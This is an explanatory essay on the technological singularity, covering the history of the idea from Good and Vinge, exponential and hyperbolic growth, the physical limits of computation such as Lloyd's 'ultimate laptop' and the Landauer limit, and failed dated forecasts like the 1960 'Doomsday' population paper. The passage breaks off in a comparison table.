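# Singularity-scale computing machines, and whether a single technology can drive human progress

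## What is a singularity-scale machine?

A singularity-scale machine is a hypothetical computer many orders of magnitude more powerful than any that exists, and powerful enough to transform society. Writers have no settled name for it. They have used "ultraintelligent machine", "superintelligence" and, most often, "technological singularity", though the last strictly means an event after which technology changes so fast that human affairs cannot go on as before and nobody can predict them. The expectation that people will build such a machine, and that it will then take over much of the work of invention, goes back to the 1960s. In 2026, many people who build AI systems hold some version of this expectation.

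Engineers compare computers by operations per second, the number of elementary calculations, such as multiplying two numbers, that a machine performs each second. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six orders are a factor of a million. A job that takes one second on one machine would take about eleven and a half days on a machine six orders of magnitude slower, and about 317 years on one ten orders slower.

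Expert opinion has at times ranged almost that widely. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine. A minority there thought the largest computers were within three orders of magnitude of the human brain's computing power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case computers might fall short by as much as ten orders of magnitude.

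### Where the idea comes from

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this way of thinking to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904, Adams generalized the rate at which coal output doubled into a "Law of Acceleration." He later extended the law to thought, and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The word "singularity" came into the subject through the mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and of the theory of computing. In a memorial article, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. That one sentence is the whole record. Ulam gives no date, does not quote von Neumann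 directly, and does not mention a machine or say what would bring the singularity about. He does say that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were right, but that his strong expectation of another calamity soon afterwards was wrong.

The idea of a singularity-scale machine comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could probably then build the equal of a human baby for many times the expense, and the equal of the baby Newton for a little more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then advance faster than ever before. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

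The version that people still quote appeared in Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965. An ultraintelligent machine, on Good's definition, "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities. So the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. (Quotations often drop the proviso.)

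Good's definition requires a machine to surpass humans in every intellectual activity, which is more than his argument needs. A machine that was better than every engineer at designing machines, but hopeless at poetry and diplomacy, would start the loop of machines designing better machines just as well. The broader requirement does let Good avoid placing all minds on a single scale. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that later writers such as Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom seem to assume such a scale without discussing it.

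Vinge connected von Neumann's word "singularity" with Good's machine. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, under *Singularity*, reprints the passage from his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*. He wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. This worried him partly as a novelist, because a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible. In a 2001 interview that the dictionary also quotes, Vinge said that he and von Neumann both expected a future that people could not know in advance, but that he thought the cause had to be something smarter than a human.

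Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, gave the fullest statement of the singularity idea. He thought superhuman intelligence might arise in a computer, in a large network together with its users, in people closely coupled to machines, or through biology. He expected the change to be sudden, by analogy with the gap between humans and other animals. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, but humans can simulate the world in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds, he argued, would open a similar gap above humans. He also thought nobody could hold the development back, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban in one place would give the lead to someone elsewhere.

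The word "singularity" has since taken on meanings beyond Vinge's. In mathematics, it is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or undefined, but Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings among futurists, few if any of whom expect anything literally infinite. Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. The Oxford philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term for every case from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including loops whose gains soon die out. By that definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun, but it may not lead to an intelligence explosion.

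### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

Much of the dispute is about the shape of a growth curve. Let *A* be a growing quantity, such as the ability of AI systems. If the speed of growth is proportional to *A* (d*A*/d*t* = *kA*), growth is exponential, so the percentage rate stays constant and every doubling takes equally long. If doubling *A* more than doubles the speed, as in d*A*/d*t* = *kA*², the percentage rate rises as *A* grows and growth is hyperbolic. An S-curve follows d*A*/d*t* = *kA*(1 − *A*/*K*). While *A* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve looks exponential, but as *A* nears the ceiling *K*, the bracket shrinks and growth slows towards zero.

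The table follows three quantities that start at 1 and reach 2 after ten years. The S-curve has its ceiling at 10.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 4 | no finite value | 3.6 |
| 40 | 16 | – | 7.4 |
| 100 | 1,024 | – | 10.0 |

The hyperbolic column takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half. Each interval is half the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 20. Mathematicians call that date a finite-time singularity. During the first decade, though, the three columns would be hard to tell apart with slightly noisy measurements. The exponential and the S-curve are still close at year 20, when they stand at 4 and 3.6, but by year 100 they differ by a factor of a hundred.

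Ord doubts that anyone working in the field takes the infinite value literally. The equation must stop fitting before that date, much as singularities in physics mark where a theory breaks down. He adds that the equation can still be useful, because a hyperbola that fits for only a few years may cover a very large rise in ability. Growth can also be faster than any exponential without ever reaching an infinite value, as when the number of doublings itself grows exponentially.

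Anything that uses up matter and energy seems certain to face some limit. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light gains volume only with the cube of time, which any exponential eventually overtakes. Knowledge has no such obvious limit, unless the number of useful facts about nature is finite.

### Three claims in one

Discussions of the singularity tend to combine three separate claims. The first is that nature allows a computer vastly more powerful than existing ones. The second is that such a computer would come quickly, because machines improve themselves or because present trends continue. The third is that this one technology would then drive most later progress. Good's short argument contains all three, and a reader can easily accept his conclusion without noticing that they are separate claims.

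Computers could become extremely powerful without bringing about a singularity. Vinge described a world in which people never manage to automate the design work that further improvement needs, so performance curves level off and nothing ever "wakes up". He thought this would probably seem like a golden age, but would also be the end of progress. In 1962, Good considered a similar outcome, in which machines hit a ceiling and are "merely fantastically useful". They would be good at finding information and translating languages, and could write music and poetry, though gifted people would find it uninspired. Good thought such a ceiling was unlikely.

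The claim about speed is harder to separate because it assumes the machine can exist, but its mechanism could work even if the machine is impossible. AI systems might speed up their own development, with each generation arriving faster than the last, and then reach a ceiling only ten or a hundred times above the starting point. Growth would look hyperbolic for a while and then level off into an S-curve. Von Neumann's remark, as Ulam reports it, describes acceleration without mentioning any special machine.

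Even if ordinary engineering took three centuries to produce the machine, it could still dominate research by doing nearly all of it from then on. Perhaps it would not need to be many orders of magnitude more capable than a human, either. Sandberg notes that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once people can copy "mental capital", meaning the capacity for skilled work, and a great many copies of a machine no more capable than a good human researcher might be enough.

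The machine might equally arrive within ten years and fail to dominate. Progress in medicine or construction also depends on trials, materials and permission, and a faster computer would reduce some of those delays more than others. In a note to Good's 1962 chapter, an editor of the book raised a related objection. Some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a long time to make progress, and human scientists might have the edge where the clues come from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor's example, psychical research, is a weak one today, but the objection does not depend on it.

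Evidence for one claim therefore gives little support to the others. A calculation from physics can show how fast matter could compute, but not when machines will reach that speed. Fitting a curve to past growth can suggest a date, but it gives no reason to think that what the curve predicts for that date is physically possible. Neither method provides much evidence about whether farming or housing would improve as fast as computers.

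Fisher and Severini divide the dispute somewhat differently, into whether intelligence is possible without biology, what time frame is right for predictions, and how technology develops over the long run. They argue that the two sides disagree mainly about the philosophy of history and much less about the technology. That seems right for dominance, where people argue from competing interpretations of industrial history, but less so for possibility, where physics gives definite answers, and for speed, which researchers have begun to measure.

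### The view in late 2026

Heads of AI companies now use Vinge's black hole metaphor. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) quotes Elon Musk saying in February 2025 that humanity was "on the event horizon of the singularity", and Sam Altman of OpenAI saying four months later that humanity was already past it. Nothing returns from inside a black hole's event horizon, so the metaphor implies that there is no way back, but it includes no measurement that anyone could use to check the claim.

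The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sets out a testable version of what he calls the superintelligence perspective, which many people in AI and AI safety share. It holds that within a few years AI systems will probably do most of the work of building better AI systems, and that this feedback will make AI progress dramatically faster. Proponents expect the process to soon produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, and expect those systems to transform the world very shortly after they arrive, whereas electricity and the internet took decades to do so. They speak of a century of technological progress in ten years, or of unprecedented rates of economic growth.

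The argument has changed in two ways since Good and Vinge. In Good's version, the ultraintelligent machine comes first and sets off the explosion. In the version Williams reports, the loop starts earlier, with systems that can do AI research, and superintelligence is the result. Hardware also gets less emphasis. Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which none of the three steps in Williams's statement mentions. Ord explains how this works in recent models, which calculate the total amount of AI labour as computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so a tenfold gain in efficiency has the same effect as ten times as many chips. Some of the orders of magnitude in a singularity-scale machine could therefore come from better programs.

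Williams leans towards scepticism because a forecast of the largest and fastest transformation in history needs unusually strong evidence. He also grants that believers have often predicted AI abilities better than their critics. In a 2022 tournament, a group of forecasters with proven records gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would score a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July 2025. He knows of no decisive sceptical argument. In his judgement, the strongest show at most that self-improvement will go more slowly than proponents expect, that superintelligence will be patchier and weaker, and that its effects will spread more gradually, but not that proponents are wrong about the direction of change.

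That concession is narrower than the title of his essay might suggest. The sceptics Williams has in mind accept that machines could in principle reproduce human abilities, which is much weaker than accepting a computer many orders of magnitude beyond present ones. If a century's worth of technological progress took seventy years, the believers would still be right about the direction of change, but hardly anyone would call it a singularity.

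## How powerful could a computer be under the laws of physics?

The singularity argument claims, among other things, that the laws of physics allow computers vastly more powerful than existing ones. They do, but the size of the possible improvement depends on what the builder can change. With the electricity supply of the largest AI data centre of late 2026 and the usual kind of circuit, computing could improve by at most about six orders of magnitude. A one-kilogram machine that turned its whole mass into energy and almost never made an error would be about 28 orders of magnitude more powerful than that data centre.

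The larger figure comes from *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) by the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd. He asked what a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could do if only the laws of physics limited it, and he called this machine the "ultimate laptop". He based his answer on constants of nature, such as the speed of light and Planck's constant, so it also applies to technologies that nobody has invented yet.

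### Energy limits speed

A computer works by changing physical states. When a bit goes from 0 to 1, something in the machine passes from one state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart, and quantum mechanics sets a least time for any such change. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy *E*, counted from its lowest possible energy, needs at least

Δ*t* = πħ/2*E*

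where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Doubling the energy halves the time. Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in the 1960s, but critics objected that he had misread Heisenberg's uncertainty relation between energy and time.

A logic gate, the device that carries out one elementary operation, can work at most 2*E*/πħ times a second if it has energy *E*. Dividing that energy equally among a thousand gates does not raise the machine's maximum number of operations per second, because each gate then runs a thousand times more slowly.

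One kilogram can supply at most *mc*² of energy, or 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules. Putting that into the formula gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

The formula is well supported. Small quantum computers that store bits on single atoms or nuclei already flip them as fast as it permits for the energy involved. But an ordinary computer can't use most of its *mc*² to compute, because that energy is locked in the mass of its particles. It also uses billions of electrons for each bit.

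### Entropy limits memory

A system with *W* distinguishable states can store log₂ *W* bits. Its entropy is *S* = *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, so its memory is at most *S*/(*k* ln 2) bits. The maximum memory of the ultimate laptop is therefore set by the largest entropy that a kilogram can have inside a litre.

Lloyd estimated the computer's memory by treating its contents as pure radiation with a total energy of *mc*². The radiation would have a temperature of about 600 million degrees and could hold 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. Nobody knows exactly which particles would exist under such conditions, but this has little effect on the estimate, because the entropy, which determines the memory, rises only with the fourth root of the number of particle types. If that number were wrong by a factor of 10,000, the memory would change tenfold.

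The result would look like a thermonuclear explosion, and he remarked that packaging problems alone make it unlikely that anyone will reach this limit. Each bit would flip about 10¹⁹ times a second, while light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the litre. A bit would therefore flip some ten billion times before a signal from the far side could reach it, so the machine would behave like a vast number of separate processors. A calculation in which every step has to wait for the one before would use hardly any of its power.

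Errors create a worse problem, because the machine has to detect them and remove them as heat through its surface, which can carry away only so much. To avoid overheating, it could make no more than about one error in ten billion operations. Even then, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output, and the energy equivalent of its own mass would pass through it in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd concluded that a real machine would have to run well below the maximum speed.

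A more conservative estimate assumes that the matter stays intact. A kilogram of ordinary material contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and the normal electrical forces between nuclei and electrons flipped it 10¹⁵ times a second, the kilogram would perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. This seems a better figure for a machine that somebody might build, though it is still very large. If each operation gave off even the minimum heat that an information-losing step must produce at room temperature, the kilogram would emit more than a hundred times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Reading out even 10²³ bits of the memory through a single channel carrying 10¹² bits per second would take thousands of years.

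### Black-hole computers

Making a computer smaller shortens the distances signals must travel, so each step can follow the last more quickly. The limit is a black hole, which one kilogram of matter forms when compressed to a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, about a trillion times smaller than a proton.

The total speed does not change, since it depends only on the energy. But a signal can travel round the hole in about the time that one bit takes to flip, so every bit can communicate with every other at each step. Memory falls from 10³¹ bits to 3.8 × 10¹⁶, less than half the chip memory of a 100-megawatt AI data centre of 2026. The hole would also evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after at most about 10³² operations.

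Getting an answer out of a black hole computer is doubtful even in theory. The programmer would have to encode the problem in the matter that forms the hole, then read the result from faint patterns in the radiation the hole gives off as it evaporates. This works only if information that falls into a black hole comes back out in scrambled form. Lloyd took work in string theory to suggest that it does, but he left the question to a future theory of quantum gravity.

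Gravity may also lower the speed limit for computers that are not black holes. Gambini, Porto and Pullin (2005) point out in *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* that ordinary quantum mechanics assumes a perfect clock. A real clock needs more mass to be more accurate, but too much mass in a small space collapses into a black hole, so even the best possible clock is imperfect. Imperfect timing blurs the computer's quantum states and causes errors. These errors grow steeply with the energy of each operation, and the machine cannot remove them faster than the speed of light allows.

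On this argument, the ultimate laptop can perform at most about 10⁴⁷ operations per second when its bits work in parallel, and about 10⁴² when they work in sequence. The limit for a one-kilogram black hole is also about 10⁴⁷. Experiments have shown the blurring that ordinary laboratory clocks cause but have not detected the far smaller gravitational part, so this bound is less secure than Lloyd's. It barely changes the estimate for the more conservative version of the laptop, which stays near 10⁴⁰.

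### The Landauer limit and reversible computing

Heat limits existing computers long before they approach any of these speeds. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing one bit must release at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *T* is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this limit, called the Landauer limit, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Erasing a bit produces heat because the basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state. Erasure sets the bit to 0 whether it held 0 or 1 before, which seems to do exactly that. But the information about which value it held has to survive somewhere, and if it is no longer in the memory, it has gone into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

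John von Neumann had guessed in the 1950s that every logical operation must give off this much heat. Landauer showed that only operations that lose information must. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who sees the output can work out the input, and the gate need not give off any heat. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate loses information and must give off heat.

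In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that every computation can, in principle, avoid the energy loss that comes from erasing information. One way to do this uses the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs. It passes the first two through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the other two, and no information is lost because the original inputs are still there. A machine built from these gates accumulates intermediate results. Instead of erasing them, it copies out the answer and then runs the computation backwards, which returns its workspace to the starting state. The energy for each step comes from a store such as a battery and goes back there afterwards.

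This explains how a kilogram can have a limit as high as 10⁵⁰. The ultimate laptop erases almost nothing except its errors. Engineers had already built reversible electronic circuits by 2000, and these gave off considerably less heat than conventional ones. Correcting errors still takes *kT* ln 2 of energy for each bit of error, however. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, add that reversible machines may have to run more slowly. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, considers it uncertain when such computers will appear and how useful they will be.

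### A computer around a star

If reversible computing never becomes practical, a civilisation could still spend its star's whole output on ordinary, irreversible computing. The Sun radiates 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Dividing this by the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin gives 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bit erasures per second. Scharf and Witkowski also get about 10⁴⁷, for a structure at 290 kelvin that turns 90% of the sunlight into useful power. They estimate that multiplying or adding two 32-bit numbers takes about a thousand bit operations, which gives roughly 10⁴⁴ such calculations per second.

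A whole star computing irreversibly would thus be more than a thousand times less powerful than Lloyd's one-kilogram computer. The two figures are consistent because the star would dissipate energy at every step, while Lloyd's computer would dissipate energy at almost none.

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that a technological species might surround its star with structures that catch all its light. A rigid shell would be unstable, so astronomers usually picture a Dyson sphere as a dense swarm of satellites. Robert Bradbury proposed nesting several Dyson spheres to form a computer, which he called a Matrioshka brain after the Russian dolls. Each shell would run on the waste heat of the shell inside it. The Landauer limit is lower at lower temperatures, so the cold outer shells could erase far more bits per joule than the hot inner ones.

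The astronomer Jason Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, found that the nesting gains nothing for computers that work at the Landauer limit. A shell at temperature *T*, fed by radiation from a source at a higher temperature *T*′, can erase bits at a rate of

(4*L* / 3*k* ln 2) × (1/*T* − 1/*T*′)

where *L* is the star's output. (The factor 4/3 is there because thermal radiation carries away a third more entropy than the same heat would in passing to a solid object at the same temperature. With a shell at 300 kelvin and a star at 6,000, it raises the Sun's total to about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷.) Now put a shell at *T*₁ around a star at *T*\*, and a colder one at *T*₂ around that. The inner shell contributes 1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*\* and the outer one 1/*T*₂ − 1/*T*₁. In the sum, 1/*T*₁ cancels, and what remains is exactly what the outer shell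 would have achieved alone. If the engines that power the computers fall short of the thermodynamic ideal, the inner shell makes the total worse.

Nesting does help computers that run far above the Landauer limit and use the same energy per operation at any temperature, because each shell can reuse the energy that the one inside it gives off as heat. In Wright's example, five shells at temperatures from 1,000 down to 10 kelvin would do work equal to 3.6 times the star's output, and infinitely many shells between the same temperatures would do 5.4 times. The material would be hard to find, because on his figures the 10-kelvin shell would be about 1,700 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and if it were a centimetre thick, it would have about eight times the Sun's mass.

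Enlarging a single shell also adds little computing power for the extra mass. A bigger shell is cooler because it spreads the same power over more area, but at the Landauer limit its computing rate rises only with the fourth root of its mass, so doubling the rate takes sixteen times the mass. Wright therefore expects any builder who has to pay for mass to prefer a fairly small, hot sphere.

He also gives figures showing how far off this is. A shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need roughly the mass of the Earth. At the time he wrote, people had put about a tenth of a square kilometre of solar panels into orbit, which blocks about one part in 10¹⁹ of the Sun's light.

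### Present hardware and the limits

NVIDIA rates its Rubin chip, a leading AI processor of 2026, at 1.75 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, with 288 gigabytes of memory. A 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of these chips reaches 7 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

The largest AI data centre by computing power is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI, a research group that uses satellite images and permits to estimate the size of such sites, estimates that it is equivalent to 1.1 million of NVIDIA's older H100 chips and has 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so the whole site performs about 2 × 10²¹.

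An operation on 8-bit numbers takes much more computation than flipping a single bit. By Scharf and Witkowski's rule of thumb, which squares the number of bits, it is equivalent to 64 bit operations. The conversion is rough, but a tenfold error would change the comparison by only one order of magnitude out of many.

| Computer | Bit operations per second | Orders of magnitude above Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
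| One Rubin chip | 10¹⁸ | −5 |
| Colossus 2 | 10²³ | 0 |
| Colossus 2's electricity, all spent at the Landauer limit at 300 K | 3 × 10²⁹ | 6 |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ | 17 |
| The Sun's output, all spent at the Landauer limit at 300 K | 10⁴⁷ | 24 |
| The ultimate laptop with the gravitational bound | 10⁴⁷ | 24 |
| The ultimate laptop without it | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 28 |

The third row is the most relevant to anyone building conventional computers. A Rubin site uses about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 8-bit operation, or nearly 800,000 times the Landauer limit for each bit operation. Transistors account for only part of that gap. Takahashi cites a 2017 figure of about 10⁻¹⁷ joules for switching a modern transistor, which is a few thousand times the limit. Much of the remaining energy goes to moving data between memory and processor.

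Conventional circuits could not close the whole gap of six orders of magnitude. They usually throw away the energy that separates a 0 from a 1 every time they switch. If that energy were as small as the Landauer limit, the random jostling of atoms would flip bits constantly. The chance of a random flip falls roughly as e^(−*E*/*kT*), so limiting errors to one in 10¹⁷ requires an energy of about 39*kT*, or 56 times the limit. That leaves a possible improvement of somewhat more than 10,000 times. Going further would take colder machines, much more power or reversible circuits.

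So physics leaves ample room for a singularity-scale machine. Such a machine would be impossible in principle only if the limits were wrong by at least a dozen orders of magnitude, and the corrections physicists have proposed so far are much smaller. Whether that much computing power would amount to intelligence is a separate question.

The comparison gives no reason to think that engineers can use this room for improvement. Lloyd warned that nobody may ever reach the limits, however ingenious designers become. His count of operations includes every change of state, whether or not anyone can control it. In one of his examples, two heavy nuclei collide in the particle collider at Brookhaven. The nuclear matter performs about 10,000 operations on 10,000 bits in the 10⁻²⁵ seconds the collision lasts, but it calculates only the outcome of that collision. He notes that most physical systems can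 in principle compute anything, given suitable control. But existing quantum computers run cold and at low energy because control is so hard.

We also can't predict from these limits when computers might reach them. Lloyd calculated that if computers kept doubling in power every two years, they would match the ultimate laptop in about 250 years, but he called it "highly unlikely" that anyone can extrapolate the trend that far. Takahashi points out that developing hardware that exploits new physical effects requires experiments, which take as long as the phenomena they study, so faster thinking would not remove this limit on the pace of progress.

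The cost is just as uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the site had cost $35.8 billion by August 2026. Buying a million times as much computing power at the same price per unit would cost about 300 times what the world produces in a year. Almost all of any such increase would therefore have to come from cheaper and more efficient computing, and the physical limits do not show what that would cost to develop.

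### What the ultimate laptop could not do

Even 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second is too slow for some problems. Many encryption systems use a 256-bit secret key, which has 2²⁵⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷, possible values. Trying them all at one operation per key would take the ultimate laptop about 7 × 10¹⁸ years, roughly 500 million times the age of the universe, and a real test takes thousands of operations per key.

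Each extra bit in the key doubles the work, so even enormous gains in speed add relatively few bits to the keys a computer can search. At one operation per key, Colossus 2, the largest data centre of 2026, could search every 101-bit key in a year, while the ultimate laptop, running at Lloyd's limit, could search every 193-bit key, a difference of 92 bits. Takahashi notes more generally that for problems whose difficulty grows exponentially with their size, more computing power brings only logarithmic gains.

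A better method can solve problems that a faster machine cannot. In 1996 Lov Grover published a search procedure for quantum computers that would find a 256-bit key in about 2¹²⁸, or 3 × 10³⁸, steps. That is 38 orders of magnitude fewer than trying every possible key, while the gap in speed between Colossus 2 and the ultimate laptop is 28 orders of magnitude. The procedure is hard to speed up with more machines because its steps have to run mostly one after another.

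## Does past growth show that a singularity is coming?

The laws of physics allow much faster computers, but they don't determine when anyone will build them. Nearly everyone who has put a date on the singularity got it by extending a curve fitted to past growth. Growth in population, output and computing power has sped up enormously over the long run, but the same records also fit curves that level off, so they don't show that growth will keep speeding up until a singularity. The most precise of these forecasts was that the human population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, when it was actually about 8.3 billion.

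### The argument from trends

Most forecasters start from Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chips had been doubling every year, and expected this to go on for another ten. In 1975 he slowed the pace to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, sold in 1971, had 2,300 transistors. NVIDIA's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion, on two pieces of silicon. That makes 26.4 doublings in 53 years, or almost exactly one every two years. (About seven of them came from making the chip bigger, and the rest from making the transistors smaller.)

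Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, generalized Moore's law into a "law of accelerating returns". He argues that although any single technology follows an S-curve and levels off, another then takes over with a steeper curve, so the chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential. His main evidence is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 can buy, which has risen since about 1900 through five kinds of machinery: electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In 2001, assuming that the pace of progress doubles every decade, he wrote that the 21st century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

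An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so Kurzweil needed another way to date the singularity. He chose 2045 because he estimated that the machine intelligence built that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. The date therefore depends on the growth curve, on his estimate of how much computing a brain does, and on the assumption that enough computing amounts to intelligence.

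The longest record of growth is that of the human population. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that from 1,000,000 BC until the 20th century, the world's population grew faster the larger it was. He used estimates of about 125,000 humans and human ancestors in 1,000,000 BC and a million in 300,000 BC, which is growth of about 0.0003% a year. In the 1960s, when more than three billion people were alive, the population grew by about 2% a year.

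Kremer explained this with two links between population and technology. Any number of people can use an idea once somebody has had it, so a larger population has more inventors and its technology improves faster. If *A* is the level of technology and *N* the population, then *A* grows at a percentage rate proportional to *N*. For most of history, better technology fed more people without making each of them much richer, so *N* stayed proportional to *A*. In this model, population therefore grows at a percentage rate proportional to its own size, or d*N*/d*t* = *gN*², which is hyperbolic growth.

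He also used a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the world's people into separate groups. If larger populations invent more, the largest group should have pulled ahead. By 1500, technology was most advanced in Europe, Asia and Africa, which together held the most people, followed by the Americas, then Australia, and then Tasmania, where people had only a few simple tools. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the population series, because population figures for dates as early as 300,000 BC aren't based on counts, but it covers only a handful of cases.

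In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson interpreted a similar record as a series of steps. He fitted two million years of world output with three exponential "modes", which he called hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled about every 250,000 years in the first, every 900 in the second and every 15 in the third. If another step multiplied the growth rate by as much as one of the earlier two, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson wrote that the pattern only weakly suggests such a step within the next century, and two earlier steps are too few to support a stronger claim. He and Kremer relied on similar guesses about prehistoric population, but Kremer saw a smooth hyperbola in them and Hanson saw sudden jumps between exponentials.

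The strongest version of the argument is that growth has accelerated through ice ages, plagues and the replacement of every important technology, so anyone who expects the acceleration to stop now needs a reason.

### The dated forecasts

Henry Adams, the American historian who generalised from the growth of coal output, proposed in 1909 that each phase of history lasts the square root of the number of years in the phase before. He dated the mechanical phase from 1600 to 1900, which is 300 years. The electrical phase would then last about seventeen and a half years and the next one about four, so human thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase instead lasted until 2000, the same calculation gives about 2025.

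| Forecaster | Year made | Basis | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams | 1909 | Square-root rule for phases of history | Thought reaches its limit in 1921, or by 2025 at the latest | Both dates past |
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | 1960 | Hyperbola through estimates of world population | Infinite population on 13 November 2026 | Date past; 8.3 billion people |
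| I. J. Good | 1962 | A guess | Machines that design better machines in 1978 | Date past |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Growth of computer hardware | Superhuman intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030 | Four years left |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | Exponential growth of computing | Singularity in 2045 | Open |

Three of the five forecasts have failed, but these failures are weak evidence about the other two, because Adams's rule was based on nothing but numerology and Good did not claim to do more than guess. Only the 1960 forecast came with an equation, a fit to data, an error estimate and a stated mechanism, so its failure is the most informative about the method.

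### The population that was going to be infinite

In November 1960, *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" by Heinz von Foerster, who worked on the theory of self-regulating systems at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. The historian MacEachern (2026) writes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that the paper became something of a sensation in newspapers and magazines around the world.

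Most biologists assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought humans might be different, because people who can talk to each other form coalitions against nature, and larger coalitions might do better. So they let the growth rate rise with population:

d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀*N*^(1 + 1/*k*)

The solution is

*N* = *K*/(*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*

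where *t*₀ is the date at which *N* becomes infinite. They collected 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the values of the three unknowns that fitted best. These were *K* = 1.79 × 10¹¹, *k* = 0.99 and *t*₀ = 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. With *k* so close to 1, the formula says roughly that the population equals 179 billion divided by the number of years left until doomsday.

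The choice of day was partly a joke. The .87 in the predicted date does correspond to 13 November, which was also von Foerster's birthday, but with an error of five and a half years, naming a particular day is meaningless.

The fit was good. Typical estimates lay within about 7% of the curve over nearly two thousand years, and *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* still describes the agreement as extremely accurate. The three also calculated that, with the formula, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By the same method, they expected their own prediction to be within about ten years.

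They themselves noticed that the curve, extended backwards, puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

The table compares the formula with the United Nations' estimates of what happened, both for the middle of the year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
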